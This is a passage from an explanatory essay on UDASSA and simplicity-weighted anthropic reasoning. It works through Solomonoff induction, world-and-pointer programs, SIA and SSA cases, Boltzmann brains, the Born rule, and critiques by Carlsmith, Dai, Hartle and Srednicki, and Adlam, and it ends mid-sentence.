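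He also reports Dai's objection that the universal distribution gives zero weight to anything no program can output, such as the results of a device that solves the halting problem. Anyone who thinks such devices might exist has a reason not to use the distribution as the measure of everything that exists.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff used a related weight, M(x), to predict a growing sequence. M(x) is the probability that a randomly programmed machine produces output that begins with x. His method, Solomonoff induction, predicts the next digit by the same rule as Müller's bit model.

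The universal distribution needs little data to learn to predict a sequence well. Suppose a computable random process μ generates the sequence, and define the error at each step as the difference between the predicted and true probabilities that the next digit is 0. Hutter and colleagues report that Solomonoff proved the expected squared errors add up to at most K(μ) × (ln 2)/2 over the whole infinite sequence. If K(μ) is 100 bits, this limit is about 34.7. Each error of at least 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the sum, so the expected number of errors that large is less than 139.

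Solomonoff induction predicts the next digit of a string from the data received so far, whereas UDASSA treats the string as a complete observer-moment, whose weight measures how likely you are to find yourself in it. UDASSA uses m because the weights under M have an infinite total, so they can't be turned into probabilities.

### A world and a pointer

A program could output your present observer-moment by containing a complete copy of it. But Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, suspected that most of a moment's weight comes from programs with two parts. The first part generates a universe like ours, in which observers evolve. The second part, the pointer, finds one observer in that universe and outputs the moment. If the world part has n bits and the pointer has k bits, the whole program contributes

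2^(−(n + k)) = 2^(−n) × 2^(−k).

The world's weight is 2^(−n), and the moment gets a fraction 2^(−k) of it. This fraction halves with every extra bit in the pointer. Finney credits this formula to Dai.

Finney expected such programs to dominate because both parts can be short. The pointer must specify where and when the brain exists, how large it is, how its neurons are arranged and which physical changes count as a neuron firing. He estimated that this would take fewer than 1,000 bits in a universe about as large as the visible one, including about 300 to locate a brain-sized region. He thought the observer-moment itself would contain at least gigabytes of information.

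Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, made similar estimates when proposing a way to compare physical theories. He would choose the theory with the smallest combined length of two programs, one that generates the universe and one that extracts what the observer sees. He guessed that a program for known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits. If we list all the stars that have ever existed by age, 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth among the planets, and 33 more pick out one person among 7 billion.

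If we combine Hutter's figure for physics with Finney's 1,000 bits for the pointer, the two-part program has about 161,000 bits. A program that contains a one-gigabyte observer-moment uncompressed has about 8 billion bits. The two-part program therefore contributes more by a factor of 2 raised to nearly the 8-billionth power. Even if Hutter's and Finney's figures were thousands of times too low, the two-part program would still be shorter.

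The weight has to take the pointer's length into account, because otherwise a useless theory would be favored. A tiny program can print 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary forever, and it eventually prints every possible observer-moment. If each moment received the program's full weight, you should conclude that you are probably an entry in a list of numbers. But a pointer to your moment must specify its number, and that number is the moment itself. The pointer is therefore no shorter than the moment written out in full, so the counting program adds almost nothing to your weight. Hutter makes the same point about theories on which every possible universe exists somewhere, which can't predict anything until we add a description of where we are.

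Christiano reaches the same two-part picture by looking for the simplest explanation of his experiences. A reader of his post *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011) objected that the thoughts alone must be simpler than the universe and the pointer, since anyone who has those two can work out the thoughts, and the best explanation would then be that nothing else exists. Christiano replied that complexity means the length of the shortest program, and that the shortest program that outputs one person's thoughts may have to generate a universe. Carlsmith compares this to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed figure generated by a very short formula. The formula and the position of a small region can take up much less space than a direct copy of the region.

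### Do the shortest programs divide so cleanly?

Carlsmith thinks the two-part picture combines two assumptions. The first is that a machine running the shortest program for your observations will build a world and then extract your observations from it. The second is that the program has separate blocks of bits for the world and the pointer. He considers the first more plausible, since a shorter program might use the same bits for both.

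He gives an example in which the bits that describe a world's physics, read as a number, also happen to be the coordinates of some place in that world. A pointer to that place needs only an instruction to reuse those bits, so the people there could have an unusually large weight, however remote the place is. Estimating the length of their pointer without looking at the world program would give the wrong answer.

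Carlsmith also questions the argument that the machine will build a world at all. The argument is that we live in an external world and Solomonoff induction converges on the truth, so the shortest programs must generate such a world. He suspects that this begs the question, since it assumes both that we know our situation and that the method will find it. The convergence theorem doesn't show that the method will find it, because the theorem concerns the accuracy of predictions. Two programs that always give the same output make the same predictions, even if only one of them contains anything like a physical world. Christiano later told Carlsmith that he doesn't endorse the two-part picture in any straightforward way.

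A comment on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* points out that, instead of writing the moment out in full, a program could compress a direct description of a mental state, or place that state in a much smaller and simpler universe than ours. The commenter asks whether the mental state of Socrates, or of a cow, has all of general relativity and quantum mechanics implicit in it. Our laws of physics help to compress the mental state of a person who has read the results of many physics experiments, but it is less clear that they help to compress a cow's.

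Even if the shortest programs do have two parts, the division between them isn't fixed. Hutter describes a short program that runs every possible program and so generates every computable universe. To find you in its output, the pointer must identify our universe, which it can do by containing the program that generates that universe. The bits that described the world are then in the pointer, and the whole program is only a constant number of bits longer. The move hardly affects the weight of your observer-moment, but it makes it harder to say how much of that weight comes from each world.

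Finney himself raised a difficulty involving quantum mechanics. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, a pointer has to specify your branch as well as your place and time. He thought this could make the pointer longer than a complete copy of the observer-moment. One solution he considered was that only one branch exists and a short program generates all the apparently random events in it.

Christiano's approach relies on the universal distribution adding up the contributions of all programs. Suppose a program reads extra random bits from its input and uses them to choose a branch. Every sequence of bits that leads to your observer-moment adds to that moment's weight. If your moment depends on ten events, each with two equally likely results, those events reduce its weight by a factor of 2^10, while a billion other events that don't affect it leave its weight unchanged. Finney's difficulty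 remains if so many events had to turn out a particular way that specifying them takes more bits than your observer-moment contains, which nobody has ruled out.

### Infinitely many observers

An infinite world can contain infinitely many observer-moments, but their total weight is still finite. This follows from the requirement that the machine can tell where a pointer ends. No pointer may then be the beginning of another, so if we choose bits by tossing a coin, the tosses can spell out at most one pointer. The probabilities of spelling out the different pointers therefore add up to at most 1. If the pointers have lengths k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on, this gives the Kraft inequality:

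2^(−k₁) + 2^(−k₂) + 2^(−k₃) + ... ≤ 1.

In a simple example, the observers are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. An observer's pointer is its number in binary with zeros in front, one fewer than the number has digits. The machine counts the zeros, adds one, and reads that many digits.

| Observers | Pointers | Weight of each | Weight of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 010, 011 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
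| 4 to 7 | 00100, 00101, 00110, 00111 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8 to 15 | 0001000 to 0001111 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

Each group has twice as many members as the one before it, but each member weighs only a quarter as much, so the group's total weight is half as large. The groups' weights add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1. If the world has a weight of 2^(−n), its infinitely many observers share that weight. The millionth observer has a 39-bit pointer and receives about one part in 550 billion of it, and all the observers after number 1,048,575 together receive about one part in a million.

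Without the zeros, the digits 10 could be either the pointer to observer 2 or the beginning of the pointer to observer 4 or 5. The total weight would also be infinite, because the observers with one-digit numbers would have a combined weight of 1/2, and so would those with two-digit numbers, those with three-digit numbers and so on.

Christiano sees unequal weighting as an advantage over rules that weight all observers equally. If infinitely many observers had the same positive weight, the total would be infinite, and if each had zero weight, the total would be zero. Under UDASSA, locating an observer who lives a 56-digit number of steps after some natural starting time requires a pointer that contains this number, usually about 185 bits, unless the number has a shorter description. UDASSA gives a proper probability distribution over infinitely many observers, but it favours some of them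 merely because they are easier to locate, which many people find hard to accept.

### The two rooms again

In the two-room case, with one person on heads and two on tails, everyone in the dark has the same experience, so UDASSA represents them all by the same string. Rice notices a difficulty with this in the similar Sleeping Beauty problem. UDASSA gives the string a weight, but this isn't yet a probability of heads. To get one, we can divide the programs that output the string according to the world they generate, and find the share of the total weight that comes from heads worlds. This assumes that each program contains a world and a pointer. We can also assume that the world part has n bits for both heads and tails.

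Suppose that every pointer is the address of a room and has k bits in either world. Each person then contributes 2^(−n) × 2^(−k), and since heads has one person and tails has two,

P(heads) = 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3.

When the lamp shows room 1, only one person from each world remains, and the probability rises to 1/2. The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives these answers.

Now suppose that pointers number the people instead. On heads there is only one person, so the pointer needs no bits, and that person contributes the world's full weight of 2^(−n). On tails it takes one bit to pick out either person, so each contributes 2^(−n) × 1/2. After we cancel the common factor,

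P(heads) = 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2,

and when the lamp shows room 1, the probability becomes 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. These are the answers of the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

| Person | Pointer, room address | Share of weight | Pointer, numbered people | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, room 1 | k bits | 1/3 | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| Tails, room 1 | k bits | 1/3 | 1 bit | 1/4 |
| Tails, room 2 | k bits | 1/3 | 1 bit | 1/4 |

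Identifying people by room address corresponds to the inspector choosing a door at random, because in the heads world half of the one-bit addresses lead to an empty room and their weight is lost. Numbering the people corresponds to the guide choosing among the occupants, which loses no weight.

In Sleeping Beauty, Rice gets a probability of heads of 1/3 if the wakings have equal description lengths and 1/2 if the lengths are unequal, but doesn't know which case UDASSA implies. Supporters often expect UDASSA to agree with SIA. Carlsmith objects that they need an argument for this, since a pointer might pick at random from the members of some reference class, which would give the SSA answer. A program that numbers people also needs a definition of a person, so writing it still requires choosing a reference class.

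Both kinds of program exist, and the universal distribution adds up their contributions. Let A be the contribution of each program that uses a room address, and B the contribution of the program that numbers people in the heads world. The heads world then contributes A + B, and the tails world contributes 2A + B, so

P(heads) = (A + B)/(3A + 2B).

If A and B are equal, the probability is 2/5. If numbering people takes 10 more bits than giving an address, B is A/1024 and the probability is about 0.3334. If giving an address takes 10 more bits, the probability is about 0.4998. Other pointers give other answers. With the code for infinitely many observers, the person in room 1 receives half of the world's weight on either outcome, and the person in room 2 receives an eighth. The probability of heads is then (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/8) = 4/9.

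A difference of 10 bits is therefore enough to move the answer almost all the way from SIA's to SSA's, and the choice of machine can easily produce a difference that large. For example, one machine might have a built-in instruction for reading the contents of a given place, while another might have one for listing people. UDASSA gives a definite answer to the two-room case only after we have chosen a machine and know which programs contribute most of the weight. We can find short programs by trying them, but there is no general method for proving that a shorter one doesn't exist.

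## Does weighting observers by simplicity give acceptable answers?

UDASSA's supporters usually recommend it for cases in which SIA and SSA give no answer, or one that few people can accept, rather than for cases like the two rooms, where simpler rules already give definite answers. The code for infinitely many observers shows how it helps, by giving half of the world's weight to observer 1, a quarter to observers 2 and 3 together, and so on.

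### Infinite worlds

Carlsmith describes a coin toss in which God creates a million identical people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and infinitely many if it lands tails. A person who accepts SIA becomes certain of tails, because that world contains infinitely more people she could be. She then has to divide this certainty equally among infinitely many rooms, which is impossible with ordinary probabilities.

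If the code supplies the weights instead, and the two worlds have equally long programs, the first million people in the tails world have all but about a millionth of that world's weight. The probability of heads is therefore less than a millionth below 1/2. In either world, she has a 1/2 chance of being in room 1.

UDASSA can also compare two infinite worlds, where SIA has to compare infinity with infinity. In one world every room is occupied, and in the other only the odd-numbered rooms are. If pointers are room numbers in the same code, the full world keeps all its weight, while the half-empty world loses the weight of its empty rooms and keeps 3/4. With equal priors, the probability of the full world is 1/(1 + 3/4) = 4/7. But if everyone in the half-empty world moves one door along, into the even-numbered rooms, that world keeps only 1/4 of its weight, and the probability of the full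 world rises to 4/5. UDASSA gives definite answers, but they depend on which rooms people occupy, which hardly seems relevant.

### How much extra observers count

The presumptuous philosopher accepts SIA, so she considers a theory with ten trillion intelligent species a trillion times as probable as one with ten. If we treat each species as one observer and use the code, the ten species have about 0.898 of their world's weight and the ten trillion have almost all of theirs. The odds are then only about 1.11 to 1 in favour of the theory with more species, because adding observers after the first few makes almost no difference to the weight.

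Carlsmith points out that this result depends on weighting people very unequally. Under the code, the tenth observer has 1/64 of the first observer's weight. If pointers were instead fixed addresses of 44 bits, which is enough for over ten trillion places, every observer would have the same weight and the odds would return to a trillion to one. The more evenly pointers weight observers, the more they favour worlds with many observers.

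The universal distribution gives a partial answer because it adds up the contributions of all programs. Suppose that a program that numbers the species takes 20 bits more than one that uses 44-bit addresses. In the small world, numbering contributes about a millionth, however few species live there, and the addresses contribute almost nothing. In the large world, the addresses contribute about 0.57, so the odds are about 600,000 to one in favor of the large world. Evidence of a million to one for the smaller theory would now outweigh them. If numbering took 30 extra bits, the odds would be about 600 million to one, and the same evidence wouldn't be enough.

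Some supporters see this as an advantage, because the distribution mixes many rules for self-locating belief and each one limits the others. Carlsmith replies that people can divide their confidence among SSA, SIA and other rules without using UDASSA.

The same uncertainty affects the doomsday argument. Nelson (2007), in *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?*, suggested that UDASSA might help to answer the argument, because a search program can find one of us more easily than a particular person in the middle of a crowded galactic empire. If pointers give people's birth ranks in the code above, someone with a rank of 60 billion has a 71-bit pointer whether 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, so her rank is not evidence for either total. But if a pointer uses just enough digits to number the whole population, it has 38 bits on the smaller total and 48 on the larger. The ten-bit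 difference multiplies the odds in favour of the smaller total by about a thousand, almost exactly the same shift as in the doomsday argument.

### Boltzmann brains

In a universe that lasts forever, a rule that counts everyone in your state equally can imply that you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. Some people hope that UDASSA avoids this because such brains are hard to locate. Carlsmith compares this to a copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal outside a library of every possible book. The library also contains *Hamlet*, but "the book on the pedestal" is much shorter than directions to the right shelf.

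Suppose a pointer gives the number of time steps since the beginning of the universe, again written in the code above, and the first Boltzmann brain in your state forms after 2^N steps. The infinitely many moments from then on together have only 2^(−N) of the world's weight. If N is comparable to the number of atoms in a brain, around 10²⁶, this is negligible compared with the weight of an ordinary brain, whose pointer might have a few hundred bits.

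However, a pointer can identify a Boltzmann brain without giving the time, by giving the location of the ordinary brain and adding an instruction to find the first later thing in the same state. If that instruction takes 20 bits, this Boltzmann brain has about a millionth of the ordinary brain's weight, which is vastly more than 2^(−N).

You should still expect to be the ordinary person, because the pointer to the Boltzmann brain contains the pointer to the ordinary person and so is normally longer. But further observations can't increase the ordinary person's advantage, since a program can look for a brain that matches those too. Someone could also design a universal machine that searches the distant future by default and needs extra bits to skip that search. On that machine, the Boltzmann brain would be more probable. UDASSA therefore offers some protection from the sceptical conclusion,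 but only if there is a reason to reject such machines.

### The Born rule

Quantum mechanics describes a system as a combination of classical configurations, each with a number called its amplitude. According to the Born rule, the probability of finding the system in a given configuration is the square of the size of its amplitude. If all the configurations exist, as in the many-worlds interpretation, it is not obvious why the squares should give the probabilities.

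Christiano treats the rule as part of the pointer. He compares two ways for a program to extract an observer from a quantum universe. Algorithm A computes the quantum state at some time and chooses a configuration at random, with probability proportional to the squared amplitude. Algorithm B does the same but uses the amplitude itself. Each algorithm uses a string of random bits to make its choice, so the weight of an experience depends on how many strings lead to it.

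Suppose a measurement has two results, up and down, with amplitudes 0.8 and 0.6. Algorithm A assigns a probability of 0.8² = 0.64 to up, and algorithm B assigns it 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57. After a thousand such measurements, most of the weight under A belongs to observers who have seen about 640 ups, and most of the weight under B to those who have seen about 571. A record with exactly 640 ups has about 17,000 times as much weight under A as under B. Real experiments match A's predictions, so a program containing A explains our experience far better than one containing B.

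One could also use B for the past and switch to A for the next experiment. Christiano rejects this because a program needs extra bits to specify when to switch, which is also why we don't expect the laws of physics to change tomorrow.

One reader objected that this amounts to saying that the Born rule fits the observations and is simple. Christiano largely accepts the point. UDASSA accommodates the Born rule but does not derive it. He claims only that A is no more mysterious than any other law of physics, and that UDASSA gives such a law a natural place because every theory needs some procedure for extracting observers.

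He does give some reasons for thinking that A is simpler. In an infinite universe the amplitudes used by B can add up to infinity, and even in a finite one B needs an extra step to turn them into probabilities. Suppose a system starts with amplitudes 1 and 0 that later become about 0.71 and 0.71. The squares add up to 1 at both times, but the amplitudes add up to 1 at first and 1.41 later, so B has to divide by a different number at different times. These reasons favor the squares over the amplitudes, but they don't rule out every other method.

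Another objection is that UDASSA should make us see too many orderly results. Ten heads in a row have a shorter description than a typical mixture of heads and tails, yet a fair coin is no more likely to produce them than any other sequence of ten. Christiano replies that a program can describe a random process and read the results from random bits. Suppose a coin has behaved randomly so far, and that a rule making it land heads from now on would take 30 extra bits. The random process gives ten more heads in a row a probability of 2^(−10), and the extra rule adds about 2^(−30), an increase of one part in a million. After a hundred heads the extra rule would account for nearly all the weight, but by then people would ordinarily suspect the coin too.

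### A computer two atoms thick

Christiano's main example is a person simulated on a computer two atoms thick. Someone can split the computer down the middle to make two one-atom-thick computers that both run the same simulation.

Suppose a thick computer running a simulation is split into two thin ones that each run the same simulation. If the original simulation counts for as much as the two thin ones put together, some simulations matter more than others even though the people in them have the same experiences, and we need a way to compare different kinds of hardware. If it doesn't, splitting the computer changes how much experience there is, and we need to know when the change happens. Christiano can't find a plausible point at which one person becomes two. The layers might already be able to run independently before anyone separates them, or they might be separate but check each other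 regularly and destroy themselves if they ever disagree.

He therefore accepts that the thick computer counts double. If a pointer to a thin computer has k bits, the thick computer has two such pointers, one to each layer. The total weight is 2 × 2^(−k) both before and after the split, so the exact moment of the split doesn't matter.

Dai asked Christiano what this implies for someone on the thick computer who has to choose between moving to a thin one and tossing a coin to decide whether to shut the simulation down. Moving would certainly halve the person's weight. The coin toss would be equally likely to leave it unchanged or reduce it to zero, which also halves it on average. If weight is all that matters, the person should be indifferent. But nobody inside the simulation could detect the move, while the coin toss has a 50% chance of killing the person.

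The claim about double weight also assumes that a pointer picks out a particular piece of matter. Another reader of Christiano's post suggested that a pointer could instead locate an early stage of the computer and then follow the computation through time. Making the computer thinner would hardly affect such a pointer. Splitting the computer would add one bit, to specify which half to follow.

| State of the computer | Total weight, pointer to a layer | Total weight, pointer that follows the computation |
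|---|---|---|
| Two atoms thick | 2 × 2^(−k) | 2^(−k) |
| After splitting into two | 2 × 2^(−k) | 2 × 2^(−(k+1)) = 2^(−k) |
| After losing one layer | 2^(−k) | 2^(−k) |

A person on the thick computer would then have no reason to fear losing a layer, and the split would still leave the total weight unchanged. But a thin computer made by removing a layer would have twice the weight of an identical one made by a split. If the removed layer kept running for a moment before it was destroyed, we would have to decide whether this was a removal or a split, which again raises Christiano's original question of when one person becomes two.

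Carlsmith doubts that we know enough about the shortest programs to choose between these pointers. A pointer that selected from a list of computers, for example, might ignore thickness. He also finds the dilemma less pressing than Christiano does, because philosophers are used to vague boundaries in things that matter.

### Identical people with unequal weights

Carlsmith thinks the main drawback of UDASSA is that it can make you more likely to be one person than another, even though both are equally real and have exactly the same experiences. Suppose God creates a million identical people in rooms numbered from 1, and a pointer gives the room number in binary. Carlsmith's machine reads three symbols, 0, 1 and an end marker, and a three-sided coin determines each symbol of its program. Every extra digit therefore divides a person's weight by three. In binary, 1 has one digit and 10 has four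 (1010), so you are 3³ = 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10. The person in room 1,000,000, whose number has twenty binary digits, has less than a billionth of the weight of the person in room 1.

He uses a bet to show why this is hard to believe. God wakes you once in room 1 and once in room 2, and you remember no earlier waking. You care only about your present waking. In binary, 2 is written 10, which has one more digit than 1, so you should be 75 per cent confident that you are in room 1. Someone offers you $30 if you are in room 1, on condition that you pay $70 if you are in room 2. The bet's expected value is

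0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5,

so you should accept. With equal weights, it would be

0.5 × $30 − 0.5 × $70 = −$20.

Carlsmith doesn't expect to leave the room and find that he was in room 1 three times out of four. Accepting the bet in both rooms loses $40 in total, and the loss recurs every time God repeats the experiment. Simplicity weighting also makes what you ought to believe about your location depend on the numbers painted on the doors. If the rooms were numbered 0 and 1, both numbers would have one digit and you should refuse the bet.

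Defenders reply that room numbers are an oversimplified example. The shortest pointer would use some other property, and it might treat people nearly equally unless there were an enormous number of them. Carlsmith has not seen anyone describe such a pointer. Each extra bit has a large effect, and a pointer that must distinguish many people needs many bits. Even if someone found a pointer that treated people more equally, it would restore the presumptuous philosopher's confidence that the universe is crowded.

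Another reply is that an infinite world requires unequal weights, so it is natural to allow them in finite worlds too. Otherwise, you couldn't compare your chances of being in room 1 and room 2 until you knew whether the row of rooms ever ended. This is a good reason to accept some inequality, but it doesn't explain why the inequality should depend on binary digits, or why you should accept the bet.

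### An arrow pointing at yourself

If being easy to find gives a person's experiences more weight, people have a reason to make themselves conspicuous. Nelson credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the example of someone who spends resources building a unique arrow that points at himself, so that a search program can find him more easily. Nelson thinks a theory that recommends this behaviour needs much more work before anyone can use it in ethics.

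Dai had already given up UDASSA when he answered Nelson, but he did not find this objection devastating. UDASSA perhaps implies that you should prefer to have such an arrow, all else being equal. It doesn't follow that you should build one, because you might have better uses for the resources and it isn't clear how much the arrow would increase your weight. The mathematician and computer scientist Bruno Marchal asked in the same exchange who would read the arrow, or even what the arrow was.

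Dai's answer makes the problem depend on numbers that nobody knows. If the arrow shortened your pointer by only ten bits, it would multiply your weight by about a thousand, and few other uses of the same resources could match that. If other people then built larger arrows, yours would no longer be easy to pick out. The total weight of a world has a fixed upper limit, so once most of it belonged to people with arrows, they could increase their own shares only by reducing one another's.

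Natural landmarks raise the same issue without any effort by the observer. Someone asked Christiano whether living near a supermassive black hole would make a person's experiences more probable. He agreed that the theory predicts many effects of this kind. He doubted that a black hole would matter much, because a program needs quite a few bits to define one, but he accepted that a landmark with a very short description would matter.

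### Which program is the shortest?

All these objections depend on knowing roughly which pointers matter, and Carlsmith doubts, more fundamentally, that we do. In one of his examples, God tosses a coin. On heads, God creates ten identical people in rooms numbered with the first ten primes. Their hats get larger from right to left, and a pigeon sits on every second hat and sings. On tails, God does something similar with ninety people. SIA immediately gives heads a probability of 1/10, and SSA gives 1/2. To apply UDASSA, you would have to know whether the shortest pointer uses primes, hats, pigeons or some property that nobody has thought of.

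You could reply that you should treat the ten people on heads equally because you can't tell which of them has the shortest pointer. This seems reasonable within one world. But it doesn't settle how to compare the ten people with the ninety, or which people to favour if there are infinitely many, and these are the cases UDASSA was supposed to help with.

Nobody carries out an ideal Bayesian calculation either, but Carlsmith does a small version of one when he works out how much a negative medical test should reassure him. He has no small version of UDASSA to work through when he guesses which program is shortest, so he trusts ordinary arguments about coins and people more than any guess about pointers. He knows of no detailed attempt to work out what UDASSA implies for the doomsday argument or similar real questions.

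Carlsmith also asks why he isn't a quark. A program that already contains the laws of physics should need fewer bits to point to a particle than to something as complicated as an observer. A supporter of UDASSA could reply that, since we are observers, pointers to observers must be shorter than they look. Carlsmith answers that this adjusts the theory after a bad prediction. But he concedes that SSA and SIA don't explain why we are observers either. They take that fact as given, and UDASSA could do the same.

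### Is there one right measure?

UDASSA also requires choosing a universal machine. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, argued that there are infinitely many and that we don't know what a good reason for choosing one would look like. The choice changes the weights in the cases above. With Carlsmith's three-symbol machine, the person in room 1 gets 27 times the weight of the person in room 10, but with the code for infinitely many observers the ratio is 64.

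Nelson noted that an ordinary Turing machine would compute the events of our universe one after another, and he thought we should then expect to see signs of this order in the physical world. Physicists instead find a universe that looks much the same in every place and direction, which he took as evidence that UDASSA is wrong or needs a different kind of machine. This evidence is weak, because the order in which a program calculates events need not appear in the events themselves.

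Dai also repeated his objection that UDASSA excludes everything non-computable, and he had come to see that most of mathematics is non-computable. He worried that an AI programmed with UDASSA could never believe in a non-computable phenomenon, whatever it observed. Marchal replied that even a simple system of arithmetic can prove that non-computable things exist. That is correct, but proving that a non-computable function exists is different from assigning a probability to the hypothesis that such a function is producing your observations. A reader of Dai's 2019 repost, *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, found it odd that a theory that allows only computable things relies on a distribution that no program can compute.

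The restriction does less harm to predictions than one might expect. Suppose that a device correctly reports which of a million programs halt. A short program can reproduce the whole list if it contains the number that halt, which takes 20 bits. It runs all million in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. The universal distribution therefore gives this list far more weight than a typical list of a million answers, and Solomonoff induction would make few serious errors in predicting it. It would still give no probability to the hypothesis that the device can solve the halting problem in general. Nelson regarded this as a merit in a scientific theory, because it implies that no such device exists, a claim that an observation could count against.

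Dai tried to include more of mathematics with a set-theoretic measure, which gives less weight to sets with longer descriptions in a formal theory of sets. The problem remained, because he then had to choose a theory of sets. He also saw that the measure would still leave out some conceivable things, such as a device that could tell whether any given statement about sets is true.

Dai concluded that we don't need a single objective measure. UDASSA requires one because a random draw needs probabilities. If you stop thinking of yourself as randomly drawn, you only need weights for the outcomes that your decisions affect. Dai suggested that these weights could express how much you care about each outcome, and so could differ from person to person. Schmied (2026), in *PSA*, says that this view and the belief in an objective measure have been debated for two decades, and thinks both have significant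 drawbacks.

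## Does an observer need a probability of being each observer-moment?

Nearly every rule considered so far uses the idea of a random draw to give you a probability of being each observer or observer-moment you might be. Some critics point out that no draw took place, and doubt that we learn anything by pretending one did. Others, including Dai after he gave up UDASSA, argue that people can decide what to do without such probabilities.

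### A draw that never happened

*Are We Typical?* (Hartle and Srednicki 2007) discusses a case much like Neal's beings on Jupiter. One theory predicts that these jovians greatly outnumber humans, and the other predicts that there are none. If the reference class includes all intelligent beings and the first theory predicts 9,999 jovians for every human, SSA implies that you are 10,000 times as likely to be human under the second theory as under the first.

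Hartle and Srednicki would accept this factor if somebody had picked one intelligent being at random from the whole solar system and found a human. But in fact, some beings on Earth noticed that they existed, called themselves humans and counted how many there were. The likelihood of this evidence is the probability that there are this many humans, summed over every possible number of jovians. It doesn't depend on how many jovians a theory predicts, because nobody has counted them. Hartle and Srednicki say that people commit the selection fallacy when they calculate as though a physical process had picked us at random, such as by placing disembodied beings in human or jovian bodies, without any evidence of such a process.

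They add that both of them are human, and that it would be wrong to apply the factor twice, which would turn odds of 10,000 to 1 into 100 million to 1. That is right, but SSA doesn't require applying it twice. Someone who uses SSA treats only himself as a random sample, and once he knows that he is human, he expects his co-author to be human too.

Garisto (2020), in *Observer Selection Effects Depend on How Observers Are Selected*, makes a similar distinction between picking an observer from a set of worlds and simply being in one of them. He argues that the observer's position is generally relevant to which world is actual in the first case but not in the second. He therefore finds no doomsday shift without assumptions he considers somewhat unreasonable.

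Hartle and Srednicki's own method has a serious cost, which their second model makes visible. A universe goes through a series of cycles, each of them red or blue, and each cycle has some chance of containing an observer who sees its colour. Let there be 100 cycles. On one theory all of them are red, and on the other only ten are. You see red. Hartle and Srednicki take the evidence to be that at least one red cycle contains an observer. If p is the chance of an observer in each cycle and R is the number of red cycles, its likelihood is

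1 − (1 − p)^R.

If observers are very rare, with p at one in ten thousand, the probability that at least one observer sees red is about 0.00995 on the first theory and 0.001 on the second, so seeing red favours the all-red theory by about ten to one. But if p is 1/2, the probabilities are practically 1 and 0.999, and seeing red is almost no evidence for either theory. Under SSA, seeing red favours the all-red theory by ten to one in both cases, because on the other theory only about one observer in ten sees red.

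### Page's reply

Page replies that we may calculate as if something had selected us, because the probabilities of what *we* might see must add up to 1. He argues that Hartle and Srednicki throw away part of the evidence when they reduce "we see red" to "someone sees red". This makes no difference in an ordinary laboratory experiment, where only one result occurs, but it does in a large universe where some observers see red and others see blue.

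Page argues that without this requirement, much of cosmology would stop being an observational science. He considers the simplest theory to be that nothing exists, which our observations refute, and the next simplest to be that everything exists. If the likelihood of our evidence is the probability that it exists somewhere, this second theory gives every possible piece of evidence a likelihood of 1, so no observation could count against it.

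This is a good argument for having some probabilities for what we see. It doesn't show that each observer should count equally, since any set of weights that adds up to 1 would satisfy Page's requirement. Srednicki and Hartle later accepted the need for such weights. In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), they call them a xerographic distribution, after xerography, or photocopying, because the weights give the probability that we are each of the many copies of our situation. In an essay with Thomas Hertog, summarised in *Essays* (2018), Hartle holds that an observation tests a theory together with its assumption about our typicality.

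When a theory is tested together with an assumption about who we are, a poor theory can survive if it is paired with a convenient assumption. Suppose every cycle in the 100-cycle model contains an observer. If we combine the theory that ten cycles are red with weights that fall only on observers in red cycles, the probability of our seeing red is 1, just as it is under the all-red theory. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) describes this as a general problem for confirming such theories, because different assumptions about who we are can lead to the same predictions. One could reply that weights favouring red cycles are contrived and deserve a low prior, but then the preference for equal weights needs its own defence.

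Azhar and colleagues argue that if a theory is correct, the expected share of observers who predict correctly is largest when they treat themselves as typical. This is a reason for observers to adopt the assumption of typicality as a common policy. Whether it is a reason for any one observer depends on why she should care about the share of observers who are right.

### Pure and superficial self-location

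The philosopher of physics Emily Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that rationality does not require an observer to assign these probabilities. Her argument does not apply to uncertainty that she calls superficially self-locating. For example, if you wake without an alarm, you may not know what time it is, but in each possible world you woke at one particular time. You are therefore uncertain about which world is actual, and what you know about your sleeping habits is evidence about that.

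The philosopher Adam Elga describes a case in which Dr Evil receives a reliable message that someone has made a duplicate of him whose experiences are exactly like his own. He no longer knows whether he is Dr Evil or the duplicate. Both exist in the same world, and he could know every physical fact about that world without knowing which of them he is. Adlam calls this pure self-locating uncertainty, and holds that rationality requires credences about it to be consistent but does not compel any particular assignment.

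Bostrom supported SSA by pointing out that if all the prisoners in Dungeon bet on blue, 90 per cent win. Adlam asks why a prisoner who wants to win his own bet should care how many others win theirs. Exact duplicates can't adopt different strategies, so none can favour herself over the rest, but they still have to decide whose winnings matter. Dungeon is not a clear case of pure uncertainty, because prisoners with different names and memories could ask which of them is in which cell, but Adlam's own example avoids this difficulty.

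Five copies of a woman sleep for a year while machines feed them. Somebody assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, and each receives food in proportion to her number, so they end up with different masses. On waking, before she can notice her size, each copy bets on her own number. If the copies want as many of them as possible to win, they should all bet on 1, because two of the five have that number. But suppose they care about each copy in proportion to her mass, an idea Adlam takes from the philosopher David Albert. If mass is proportional to food, they should all bet on 10, because the copy with that number has 10/18 of the total mass and the two copies with the number 1 together have only 2/18.

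Caring about people by weight is odd, but in other cases unequal concern is quite natural. A Boltzmann brain vanishes before it can spend any winnings, so you could reasonably ignore such brains when you bet on whether you are one. You would then act exactly like someone who is certain of being an ordinary person. Adlam concludes that, in bets of this kind, the credences just restate how much the bettor cares about each candidate. If c₁, c₂ and so on are those amounts of concern, the credence that suits them is

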